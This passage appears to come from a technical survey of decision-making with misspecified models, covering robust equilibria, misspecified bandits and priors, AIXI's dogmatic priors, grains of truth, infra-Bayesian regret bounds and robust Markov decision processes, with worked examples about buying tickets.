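Doubt makes a different mistake, correlation neglect, worse. Some buyers don't realise that sellers ask more for better goods. Suppose that half of all sellers ask 1 and half ask 2, that half of the goods are worth 1.2 and half 4.4, and that the higher price goes with the better good nine times in ten. The buyer gets the good, and pays their own bid, if the bid is at least the asking price. A bid of 2 earns 0.80 on average and a bid of 1 only 0.26. A buyer who thinks price and value are independent expects 0.80 from bidding 2 and 0.90 from bidding 1, and so bids too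 low. The recorded prices and values are correlated, so the buyer rightly distrusts the model. But caution favours the bid that buys less. With c = 1, the buyer values bidding 2 at 0.35 and bidding 1 at 0.59, so the lower bid's apparent advantage grows from 0.10 to 0.24. Lanzani shows that if bidding zero is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in such a market, it is also a c-robust one.

### Cycles of trust and doubt

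A statistically sophisticated agent may never settle on one action either. Lanzani considers a central bank that chooses between a conservative and an aggressive monetary policy and does not know that the aggressive one makes inflation more variable. The bank's model explains the results of the conservative policy perfectly, so the bank comes to doubt the model less and switches to the aggressive policy. That policy produces inflation the model can't explain, so the bank doubts the model again and returns to the conservative policy. If c is small enough, neither policy is a c-robust equilibrium.

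Theorem 3 covers such cases. If the share of time the agent spends on each action converges, the limit is a mixed c-robust equilibrium, in which those shares determine the best-fitting models and the strength of the agent's doubt. At least one such equilibrium always exists. Lanzani considers the result consistent with the policy cycles that Sargent documented, but the model is a deliberately simple illustration and was not fitted to historical data.

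The agent with red and blue tickets behaves similarly. With c = 0.05, buying raises its doubt until it prefers the sure payment of 0.45. While it takes the payment, LLR stays the same and t grows, so its doubt fades and it buys again. In the long run it buys in about 39 per cent of rounds and earns 0.43 a round, compared with 0.40 for an agent that never doubts. A smaller c would bring its earnings closer to 0.45.

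### What the theorems assume

The agent in these theorems maximises its payoff in the current round and never experiments to learn. Lanzani gives an example of what can go wrong if it plans ahead. The chance of drawing a black ball from an urn is either 0.7 or 0.3, and the agent gives the two possibilities equal weight. A correct bet on the colour pays 1. Opting out pays 0.55 and still lets the agent see the ball. The agent plans to opt out once and then bet on the colour it saw, a bet it values at 0.58. But if seeing a black ball raises κ from 0 to 2, the bet is worth only 0.37 to the agent, so it opts out again, abandoning its plan as the maxmin agent does with Ellsberg's urn.

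The theorems also assume that the distribution of each action's results never changes. Suppose an agent with models 0.5 and 0.6 sees 10,000 rounds in which 60 per cent of tickets succeed, and then the chance of success drops to 0.1. LLR/t is an average over the whole record, so with c = 0.05 the agent keeps buying for about 6,700 more rounds and loses about 2,300 in total. An averaging agent with the same models would never stop buying.

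Finally, the agent has to know every possible outcome and its utility. Its models must also give every outcome that can occur a probability that isn't vanishingly small compared with the true one. Lanzani needs this condition so that no result rules out a model in finite time. It excludes the example in which the ticket carries an unsuspected debt of 10. Safety is defined by the worst outcome the agent has listed, so it offers no protection if the debt comes with the sure payment instead.

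## Bounds on the loss from approximate models and universal priors

Lanzani's theorems describe where an agent with wrong models ends up after a very long time. Computer scientists have proved results, neither very reassuring, on two questions the theorems don't cover: how much the agent loses if its models are only slightly wrong, and whether it could avoid the problem by using a set of models so large that the truth is bound to be in it.

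### Models that are slightly wrong about every action

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among many actions and sees only the reward of the action it takes. The ticket problem becomes a bandit problem if a seller offers thousands of kinds of ticket and the buyer learns only the outcomes of the tickets it buys. In a linear bandit, each action has d known numbers, called features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the weights, but it can estimate them from well-chosen trials and use them to predict the rewards of actions it has never tried.

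Real rewards are rarely exactly linear, so suppose that the best linear formula is off by at most ε:

|average reward of a − θ · a| ≤ ε for every action a,

where θ is the list of weights and θ · a is the weighted sum of the action's features. With ε = 0.01, a ticket that the formula values at 0.50 is worth between 0.49 and 0.51. An agent that knew θ could pick the ticket with the highest predicted value and lose at most 2ε, or 0.02 a round. But the agent has to find θ by trial.

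Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this can take exponentially many trials. In their example, an agent makes a series of two-way choices that lead to one of a vast number of end points, only one of which gives a reward. A linear formula predicts the value of every choice fairly well, but the agent still has to search the end points one by one, even if it knows the whole tree of choices.

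*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) gives a bandit version of the argument that is easier to follow. Suppose one of a million tickets always wins and the rest always lose. Each ticket is described by a list of 11,053 features, and the product of two lists is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. The features can be chosen so that the product of any two different lists is between −0.1 and 0.1, while the product of a list with itself is 1. If θ is the winning ticket's list and the prediction for each ticket is the product of its list with θ, the prediction is 1 for the winner and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other ticket, so it is never off by more than 0.1. But when the agent tries a losing ticket, it learns nothing about which of the others wins, so it needs about 500,000 trials on average to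 find the winner.

Du and colleagues point out that almost any randomly chosen features make their tree this hard. But the rewards are as unhelpful as possible, and real problems may be much easier.

In general, for some sets of features and enough actions, finding an action within δ of the best takes on average at least

½ · exp[ (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² ] trials,

for any δ above ε, even if each trial reveals an action's average reward exactly. An agent that accepts a larger loss can do far better. Lattimore and colleagues show that at most 4d · ln ln d + 16 trials are enough to find an action within δ of the best, for any δ above 2ε(1 + √(2d)).

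The method chooses actions to try for the information they give, whether or not they look promising. The predicted reward of an untried action is a weighted sum of the observed rewards, each of which may deviate from the linear formula by up to ε. A theorem from the design of experiments guarantees that there is a small set of trials for which the sizes of these weights add up to at most √(2d). The deviations can therefore distort a prediction by at most ε√(2d), however many actions there are.

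For ε = 0.01, the bounds come to:

| Features | Trials needed for a loss just above 0.01 | Trials needed for a loss of 0.02 | Loss guaranteed cheaply | Trials for that guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 118,000 | 11 | 0.30 | 627 |
| 200 | 32 billion | 251 | 0.42 | 1,350 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁵⁴ | 18 trillion | 0.91 | 7,747 |

The proved guarantee is a loss of about 3ε√d, or 0.3 for 100 features. The result is often summarised as ε√d, which describes only how the loss grows. If the best ticket is worth 0.60, the agent is guaranteed only to find one worth about 0.30, which is less than the sure payment of 0.45. The theorems also leave a wide gap between this guarantee and the lower bound, which for 100 features is too weak to matter once the agent accepts a loss of 0.02. The exponential lower bound is a serious obstacle only with many features, or for an agent that insists on a loss barely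 above the model's own error.

This problem doesn't arise in ordinary forecasting, where the test cases come from the same source as the training data and the average squared error of a linear forecast tends to something of order ε², with no factor of d. A decision maker looks for the highest prediction, which may well be where it has little data. A formula whose forecasts for the tickets are within 0.01 on average can therefore be a poor guide to which ticket to buy.

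### The loss over many rounds

When rewards are noisy and every trial counts towards the total, Lattimore and colleagues bound the regret over n rounds with k actions by

C · [ √(d · n · log(nk)) + ε · n · √d · log n ],

where C is a constant. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning, and its average per round shrinks to zero. The second is the cost of the model's error, which continues for as long as the agent plays. If we ignore C and the factor log n, which the agent can avoid if it knows ε, the two terms are equal at about log(nk)/ε² rounds, whatever the number of features. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 tickets, that is roughly 200,000 rounds. Up to then, the agent should worry more about its lack of data than about its formula.

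Lattimore and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved by much when there are about as many actions as rounds. With a few actions, the agent can try them all and ignore the features.

When actions have delayed effects and the agent discounts each later round by a factor γ, the bound on its total loss grows to the order of ε√d/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and d = 100 features, this is about 10. But if the reward in each round is at most 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

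Later work mostly extends these bounds to new settings. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) covers problems where the available actions change from round to round and depend on earlier rounds. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) deliberately introduces misspecification by replacing an unknown distribution of situations with a sample, then uses an algorithm that tolerates the resulting error. The designer can halve this error by collecting about four times as many situations, but someone with a wrong model of the world usually can't reduce their error this way.

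*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) eliminates the lasting loss by assuming instead that the formula's error on an action is at most a fixed fraction of the amount by which that action falls short of the best. If the best ticket is worth 0.60 and the fraction is one tenth, the formula may be off by up to 0.04 for a ticket worth 0.20, but it must be exact for the best ticket. When the fraction is small enough, the average loss goes to zero. The assumption sets a sensible standard for a model's accuracy, but the agent can't check it in advance because it doesn't yet know which ticket is best.

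### A prior that is slightly wrong

An agent may also have good models but the wrong weights on them. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, study this for Thompson sampling, which is another name for the posterior sampling of the last section. They measure the error in the prior by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any event. If nature draws the environment from one prior and the agent uses another, the agent loses at most

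2 · H² · TV · B

over H rounds, compared with Thompson sampling from the right prior. TV is the total variation between the priors, and B is the largest possible difference between the average rewards of two actions.

In each round, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2 · TV on average, so the chance of any change over H rounds is at most 2 · H · TV. After such a change, the agent might lose B in every round, which gives the second factor of H in the bound. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound, so the square of H is unavoidable in the worst case.

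Suppose an agent meets many ticket sellers and plays H rounds with each. Its prior fits 99 per cent of the sellers but omits the other 1 per cent, whose tickets succeed with probability 0.1. TV is then 0.01 and B is 0.35. Over 10 rounds the bound is 0.70, while the largest conceivable loss is 3.5. At 50 rounds the bound reaches the largest conceivable loss, 17.5, so it gives no information for 50 or more rounds.

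The bound therefore covers models that the agent has left out, as long as they are rare and the game is short. It is uninformative when every model is slightly wrong. If the agent's only model is a chance of 0.500 and the true chance is always 0.501, the two priors have no model in common, so TV is 1, its maximum. The linear bandit bounds, by contrast, allow a small error in every action's value, but one large error makes ε large and the guarantee too weak to be useful.

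The theorem also requires that small changes in the agent's weights cause only small changes in its behaviour. An agent that averages its two models and takes the better option doesn't meet this requirement. It buys the ticket when its weight on the 0.6 model is 0.626 but refuses when the weight is 0.624. If it sees the results only of tickets it buys, a weight of 0.624 leaves it in the self-confirming trap described in the last section.

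### Every computable environment

Ray Solomonoff suggested in the 1960s that a forecaster could average over everything a computer could generate. Marcus Hutter extended this to agents in 2000. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the resulting mixture ξ for an agent that alternates between taking actions and receiving percepts, each consisting of an observation and a reward:

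ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p that output these percepts when given these actions.

The programs run on a universal machine, a computer that can simulate any other, and short programs get more weight than long ones. Random bits in a program can represent chance. Hutter's agent, AIXI, chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ.

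For forecasting, the mixture has the log-loss guarantee that holds for any Bayesian average. If a program of 1,000 bits describes how the ticket's chance of success drifts, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that program's by at most 693 nats, or less than 0.001 a round over a million rounds. This holds even if nobody thought of the drift. The same is true of the unsuspected debt, since the class contains programs for any computable cause, including ones that impose a charge of 10 after one failure in eight. However, the designer must still choose a finite set of percepts and a range of rewards, and the agent can't consider an outcome that these give it no way to register. If the rewards run from 0 to 1, for example, no reward can represent a debt of 10.

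The large class does not help the cautious rules choose between policies. It includes an environment that gives no reward whatever the agent does, so the maxmin rule gives every policy a score of zero. Leike and Hutter prove a similar result for Pareto optimality. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but so is every other policy, because for any policy and any given rival, there is a computable environment in which the policy gets more reward than the rival.

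### An agent outside its own class

AIXI is not computable, and neither is any other forecaster that can learn to predict every computable environment. Suppose a ticket issuer runs a copy of the buyer's forecasting program and makes the ticket succeed exactly when the program puts the chance of success below 0.5. If the program always finishes, the issuer is computable too, but the forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5 in every round, so the program never learns to predict the issuer.

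A world that contains a second AIXI, or the machinery that produces the agent's own actions, is in general not computable, so it is outside AIXI's model class and realizability fails. A world that only takes AIXI's actions as input can still be computable.

Game theorists know this as the grain of truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an infinitely repeated game come close to a Nash equilibrium if each responds optimally to its beliefs and gives some positive probability (a grain of truth) to what the others actually do. But optimal responses to beliefs about a class of strategies often lie outside the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects in each round. One class contains the strategies that cooperate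 until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. If the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response can lie outside it.

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can ask the oracle whether a given program, which may also consult the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer correctly when the probability is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability equals p. If the contrary issuer asks whether its own ticket is more likely to succeed than fail and then does the opposite of the answer, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The ticket then succeeds half the time, so the buyer can correctly value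 it at 0.50 and buy it.

Leike and colleagues use such an oracle to construct a class that contains all computable strategies and the optimal responses to beliefs about the class. The oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on its answers, although in general nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. Agents that use Thompson sampling in unknown environments come close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run.

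Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, write that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem because it concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. The new proof covers ordinary Bayesian players in known repeated games, Thompson sampling in unknown ones, and an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour.

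This solves the theoretical puzzle by showing that agents can include each other in their models without contradiction. It helps much less with missing models in practice, because the players must all consult the same oracle. Any real agent also has limited time and memory, so its environment will contain things too complicated for it to model.

### Priors that the data never correct

Even if the true environment is in its model class, AIXI may never act well. Its mixture depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice matters little for forecasting in the long run, since it changes the total error by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that this guarantee does not extend to actions.

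They take any computable policy, such as "always accept the sure payment", and construct what they call a dogmatic prior. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ as long as the agent follows the policy, but pays zero forever once it deviates. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ,

where ε is now a small number of the designer's choosing. As long as the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no evidence can change their relative weights. The agent gives ν a weight of 1/(1 + ε) forever. Any deviation is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), and the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects the policy to pay more than ε.

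With ε = 0.1, the agent is 91 per cent sure that buying a ticket would ruin it, so it values buying at no more than 0.091 and takes the guaranteed 0.45 in every round. Watching a million tickets succeed would not change this belief, because ν predicts the same successes as long as the agent doesn't buy. Receiving any reward after buying a ticket would refute ν, but the agent never buys one.

This prior passes the usual tests of a good forecaster, since its total log loss is at most 3.0 greater than the original mixture's for any sequence of percepts. Leike and Hutter note that a similar prior could make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right in a guessing game, where tossing a coin would get half right. For an agent with a finite lifetime, they also construct an "indifference prior", under which rewards don't depend on actions, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric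 General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action.

A reasonable objection is that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these priors are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the machine be able to simulate a standard one with few extra bits doesn't exclude them, since the dogmatic machine needs only four when ε = 0.1. The examples show that including the true environment in the model class guarantees good forecasts of what the agent will see, but guarantees little about the options it doesn't try. They don't show that ordinary priors are this bad.

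### Missing probability

Some programs print a few percepts and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this gap to interactions that end after a finite time, and the gap is commonly read as the agent's chance of dying. Leike and Hutter treated it mainly as a technical device. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to read the gap as total ignorance about what comes next. On this reading, the agent has an imprecise belief and can value its options with the Choquet integral, the average for non-additive weights that Mukerji's cautious decision maker uses.

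How the agent interprets the missing probability can change its decision. Suppose it must choose between a ticket that pays 1 on success and a payment of 0.45 that arrives on either success or failure. The mixture gives success and failure a probability of 0.4 each, with 0.2 missing. If the missing part is death, worth zero, the ticket is worth 0.40 and the payment 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, so the agent chooses the ticket. If the missing part could be either success or failure, a cautious agent still values the ticket at 0.40 but values the payment at 0.45, so it takes the payment. If the agent also considers it possible that the payment never arrives, the missing part adds nothing in the worst case, and the payment is worth 0.36 under both interpretations. Wyeth and Hutter recover AIXI's usual value function as a special case of their approach, but find that some ways of assigning utilities to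 death have no equivalent Choquet integral.

This combines the Bayesian and cautious traditions in one agent, but it doesn't make the agent cautious about environments outside its class. The gap comes from programs in the class that stop producing output, and its size doesn't measure the chance that every program is wrong.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Making the agent experiment is the obvious remedy for a dogmatic prior, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends adding exploration to AIXI, for instance by Thompson sampling. But experiments can be fatal to the agent, even when its model class contains the true environment.

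Suppose the ticket problem lasts 1,000 rounds and the agent has two models, one of which is exactly right. Under the harmless model, each ticket succeeds with probability 0.6. Under the ruinous model, the first ticket pays nothing and bars the agent from all further payments, including the sure payment. The agent can learn which model is right only by buying a ticket.

| Policy | Total if tickets are harmless | Total if the first purchase is ruinous |
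|---|---|---|
| Buy from the start | 600 | 0 |
| Never buy | 450 | 450 |

A Bayesian agent buys if it gives the harmless model a weight above 0.75. With a weight of 0.7 it never buys, and loses 150 compared with the best policy if tickets are harmless. With a weight of 0.8 it buys, and loses 450 if the first purchase is ruinous. A maxmin agent never buys. The lowest expected loss that any policy can guarantee is 112.5, achieved by buying at the start with probability one quarter and otherwise never buying. That is 0.11 a round, and the loss per round stays the same however long the game lasts. Delay doesn't help, because the agent can't learn which model is right before its first purchase.

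According to Leike and colleagues, a Bayesian agent may never learn to act optimally, even when its prior contains a grain of truth, because the agent avoids actions that look dangerous and so never gathers the evidence that would correct the prior.

Thompson sampling does gather the evidence. If the agent starts with equal weights and draws a new model every round, it buys with probability one half in each round until its first purchase. The chance that it has not bought after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. If the first purchase is ruinous, the agent almost certainly ruins itself. Yet the theorems on Thompson sampling still hold, because they guarantee that the agent will eventually do about as well as possible from whatever position it is then in. Once the seller has barred it, no policy earns anything, so its behaviour counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that an agent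 can meet this standard by walking into a trap, and they leave open what a better standard would be.

The difficulty disappears when the agent can recover from every mistake. Leike and Hutter cite a result by Hutter that a Bayesian agent learns to act optimally if it can always get from any state to any other and looks further ahead as time goes on. A buyer with ample funds is in roughly this position, because it can pay the debt of 10 and stop buying. A buyer whom the same debt would bankrupt could not recover from its first bad ticket.

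## Regret bounds for hypotheses that describe only part of the environment

AIXI's model class can contain the true environment only if one of its models describes that environment exactly. Since 2020, Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis can describe some regularities of the environment and leave the rest open. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which they wrote as Diffractor and Vanessa, gives the example of a string of bits in which every other bit is 0. The remaining bits may come from a process too complicated for the agent to model, but the agent can still learn the pattern and use it.

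### A ticket with a minimum success rate

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define a hypothesis H as a rule that gives each action a credal set H(a) of distributions over outcomes. An environment satisfies H if the distribution of outcomes is always in the set for the agent's action, whatever has happened before. Within the set it can change in any way, even in response to the agent's past choices. The value that H guarantees is

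V(H) = max over actions a of [min over p in H(a) of the expected reward of a].

In the ticket problem, let H be "the chance of success is at least 0.5 in every round and may otherwise vary in any way". Buying is worth at least 0.5 under H and the sure payment is worth 0.45, so V(H) is 0.5 and the agent buys. Suppose the true chance alternates between 0.9 and 0.5. No model with a fixed rate is correct, and even the best-fitting one, 0.7, is off by 0.2 in every round. But H is true, so its guarantee holds, and the agent averages 0.7.

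If the chance then falls to 0.1, H is false. An agent with no other hypothesis keeps buying and loses 0.35 a round, just as a maxmin agent does when the truth lies outside its credal set.

The remedy is to add a second hypothesis, "anything may happen", under which the chance of success can be any number from 0 to 1. This hypothesis is true of every ticket that either succeeds or fails, but under it the agent can guarantee only the sure 0.45. The agent aims to average about 0.5 or more if the first hypothesis is true, and about 0.45 if only the second is.

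A simple rule achieves both. The agent buys until its total is 20 below what it would have earned by always taking the sure payment, and takes the sure payment from then on. Its total never falls more than 20.45 below that amount. If the chance of success is always at least 0.5, the probability that the agent ever stops buying is below 0.04 per cent, however long it plays.

The rule can be slow to react, though. After 1,000 rounds at an average of 0.7, the agent is 250 ahead of the sure payment. If the chance then drops to 0.1, it keeps buying for about 770 rounds before it is 20 behind. This delay is consistent with a bound on total regret, because the early gains offset the later losses. An agent that stopped once it was 20 below its highest lead would stop about 57 rounds after the drop, but over a long enough game it would sometimes stop even when the first hypothesis was true.

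### An update that keeps to the plan

Agents that judge by the worst case tend to abandon their plans when they learn something, as the maxmin agent did with Ellsberg's urn. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by recording more than probabilities. Its basic object is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of them negative in the simplest version. It gives a payoff f the value

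λ · E[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ.

The lower expectation of f is the lowest value that any affine measure in a set assigns to f, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation.

When the agent observes an event, it keeps only the part of each distribution that is consistent with the event. It then adds to the offset whatever its plan would have earned, on average, in the branches that the observation ruled out. Finally, it shifts and rescales all the values together so that a sure 0 is worth 0 and a sure 1 is worth 1. This step doesn't change the ranking of the options.

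Diffractor and Vanessa use a fair coin to explain why the offset is needed. The agent sees the coin land and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent assigns no probabilities to them. In Copy, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

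Its best plan is always to say "tails", which earns 0.5 on average in Copy and 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" when the coin lands heads would earn 1 in Copy but only 0.25 in Reverse Heads. Now suppose the coin does land heads:

| Answer after heads | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads", without offsets | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "tails", without offsets | 0 | 1 | 0 |
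| "heads", with offsets | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails", with offsets | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.50 |

The offsets are what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails, 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. They give each answer the same value that the corresponding plan had before the toss, so the agent still prefers "tails". Without them, the agent has no reason to keep to its plan.

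The same method works for Ellsberg's urn. An agent that planned to bet on black or yellow learns that the ball is not yellow. It adds to each distribution the 10 that yellow would have paid, multiplied by yellow's probability under that distribution. Black is then worth 6.67 under every distribution, but red may be worth as little as 3.33, so the agent picks black as planned.

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice can depend on events that did not happen. If yellow would have paid nothing, the offsets are zero and the agent picks red, although it faces the same choice after the draw. Al-Najjar and Weinstein objected to this dependence. Appel and Kosoy accept it because they want the agent to do what its earlier self would have advised. When the set contains a single affine measure, the offset is the same for every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Aryal, Banerjee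 and colleagues confirmed this in what they describe as the first implementation of such an agent (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026).

### Hypotheses written as equations

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the first detailed regret bounds. In one of its examples, a city sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights. A hypothesis specifies the average total of these trips and the average traffic on another road, but not the split, which may change daily in any way.

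Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic within each hypothesis. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the data so far, selects the one with the highest guaranteed value, and repeats the best action under that hypothesis. If the outcomes agree with the hypothesis, the agent earns at least the guaranteed value, which is no lower than that of the true hypothesis. Otherwise, the agent can rule out many hypotheses at once, which can't happen very often.

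The benchmark is N · V(H) over N rounds, where H is the true hypothesis. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with N, the regret is at most of the order

(R / S) · d² · w^(5/6) · √N.

Here d is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and w is the number of independent equations in each hypothesis. R is large when the equations are badly scaled, and S is small when a credal set meets the edge of the space of outcomes at a shallow angle. Because the bound grows with √N, the average loss per round tends to zero. The number of actions doesn't appear, so the bound holds even if there are infinitely many.

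Kosoy's theorem requires four conditions:

- Each credal set depends only on the average outcome.
- Linear equations define the set, with no inequalities beyond those that define the outcomes themselves.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- A finite number of parameters identifies the hypothesis, and they enter the equations linearly.

The second condition excludes hypotheses such as "the chance of success is at least 0.5", because when the only outcomes are success and failure, an equation either fixes that chance exactly or leaves it completely open. Kosoy adopted the condition because inequalities can make learning very slow. She gives a family of hypotheses, close to half-spaces in D dimensions, for which every agent's regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)). For D = 21 this is N^0.9, and no fixed exponent below 1 gives an upper bound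 for every D.

A similar difficulty arises with the linear formulas of the last section, where replacing a slightly wrong model with a true but vaguer hypothesis does not make the search any easier. If a formula is off by at most 0.01, then the hypothesis "every ticket is worth within 0.01 of what the formula predicts" is exactly true, and it guarantees a value within 0.02 of the best ticket's. But Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound still applies, so with 1,000 features an agent may need trillions of trials to find a ticket that good.

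### Any finite list of hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy's later theorems allow inequalities and so cover the two ticket hypotheses. They measure regret against every true hypothesis at once, which means that the agent has to do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. Over T rounds, the regret is at most

2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

The agent repeatedly estimates the outcome of each action. β bounds the total error of these estimates relative to a true hypothesis, and α bounds the total amount by which they overstate the reward. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The decision-estimation coefficient, dec(ε), measures how much regret the agent can incur per round under hypotheses that its data would hardly distinguish from its current estimate.

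The estimates need a separate check for optimism because a hypothesis with an inequality cannot provide that check. Suppose an action's actual reward is 0.8, a true hypothesis requires the reward to be at least 0.7, and the agent keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent receives 0.1 less than it predicts every time.

Appel and Kosoy's estimator works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it, and a further, pessimistic bettor profits if the forecasts overstate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. Since no bettor can win more than everything, neither kind of error can continue indefinitely. For a list of K hypotheses this gives

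β ≤ ln(2K/δ) and α ≤ √T · [2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))].

For the two ticket hypotheses, with a suitable δ, the whole bound is about 0.14 a round after 10,000 rounds and 0.017 after a million. The first figure is useless because the values that the two hypotheses guarantee differ by only 0.05. The second figure guarantees an average of 0.483 if the chance of success is always at least 0.5. The simple stopping rule has an expected total loss of only about 20 over the same million rounds, but it works only for this problem. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is general, though they do not show that an agent could run it efficiently on large problems.

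### Adversarial bandits

Computer scientists have an older method for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. In an adversarial bandit problem, rewards may change in any way from round to round, and regret is measured against the best single action in hindsight. With k actions and N rounds, the best algorithms have regret of order √(k · N) without any hypotheses about the environment.

For the ticket, this benchmark is at least as good as the infra-Bayesian one:

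| True chance of success | Best guarantee of a true hypothesis | Best fixed choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 throughout | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Alternating between 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 in the first half, 0.1 in the second | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.45 | 0.45 |

An agent that only has to choose between a ticket and a sure payment should therefore use an adversarial algorithm, as Kosoy acknowledges for problems with few actions. With a very large or infinite number of actions, adversarial methods also require the reward to vary regularly with the action, for example linearly. The reward might not do so in the traffic problem, because drivers could suddenly change their habits when a light's duration crosses some threshold.

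The hindsight benchmark also becomes unattainable when actions have lasting effects. Appel and Kosoy cite a theorem showing that, in episodes of several steps, regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length. Regret against the guaranteed value avoids this, but only because the guaranteed value is an easier benchmark to meet.

### Robust Markov decision processes

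A Markov decision process describes lasting effects through states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published work on robust versions, which replace each of these distributions with a set of distributions. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst case.

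Suppose a ticket succeeds with a chance of at least 0.5, but each purchase may bar the buyer from all further payments, with a chance of at most 0.05. The buyer can plan backwards from the last round:

| Rounds left | Buy now | Take 0.45 now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.500 = 0.975 | 0.45 + 0.500 = 0.950 |
| 3 | 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.975 = 1.426 | 0.45 + 0.975 = 1.425 |
| 4 | 0.5 + 0.95 × 1.426 = 1.855 | 0.45 + 1.426 = 1.876 |

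The cautious buyer takes the sure payment until three rounds are left and then buys. This calculation assumes that nature can choose the worst distribution separately in each state.

The buyer here already knows the sets. According to Appel and Kosoy, most research on learning in robust processes assumes that the agent trains in an accurate simulator and that each set is a ball of distributions around the simulator's distribution. They drop both assumptions, so the agent has to learn the sets from the real environment. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their regret bound is of order H · √(S³ · A · T), ignoring logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew as T^(2/3).

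The improvement matters only in long runs. With 10 steps, 10 states and 2 actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new regret bound falls below 1 per episode after 200,000 episodes. Before then, the bound gives no information, because the theorem covers models that guarantee a reward of at most 1 per episode. The agent also starts over in each episode, so the theorem doesn't cover mistakes from which it can never recover.

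### Environments that respond to the policy

In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy discussed two problems that the theory addresses. The true environment may be outside the agent's hypotheses, and it may simulate the agent. The contrary ticket issuer of the last section poses both problems, since it runs the buyer's own forecasting program to defeat it. The issuer satisfies "anything may happen", so the buyer can secure 0.45 a round without modeling its own program.

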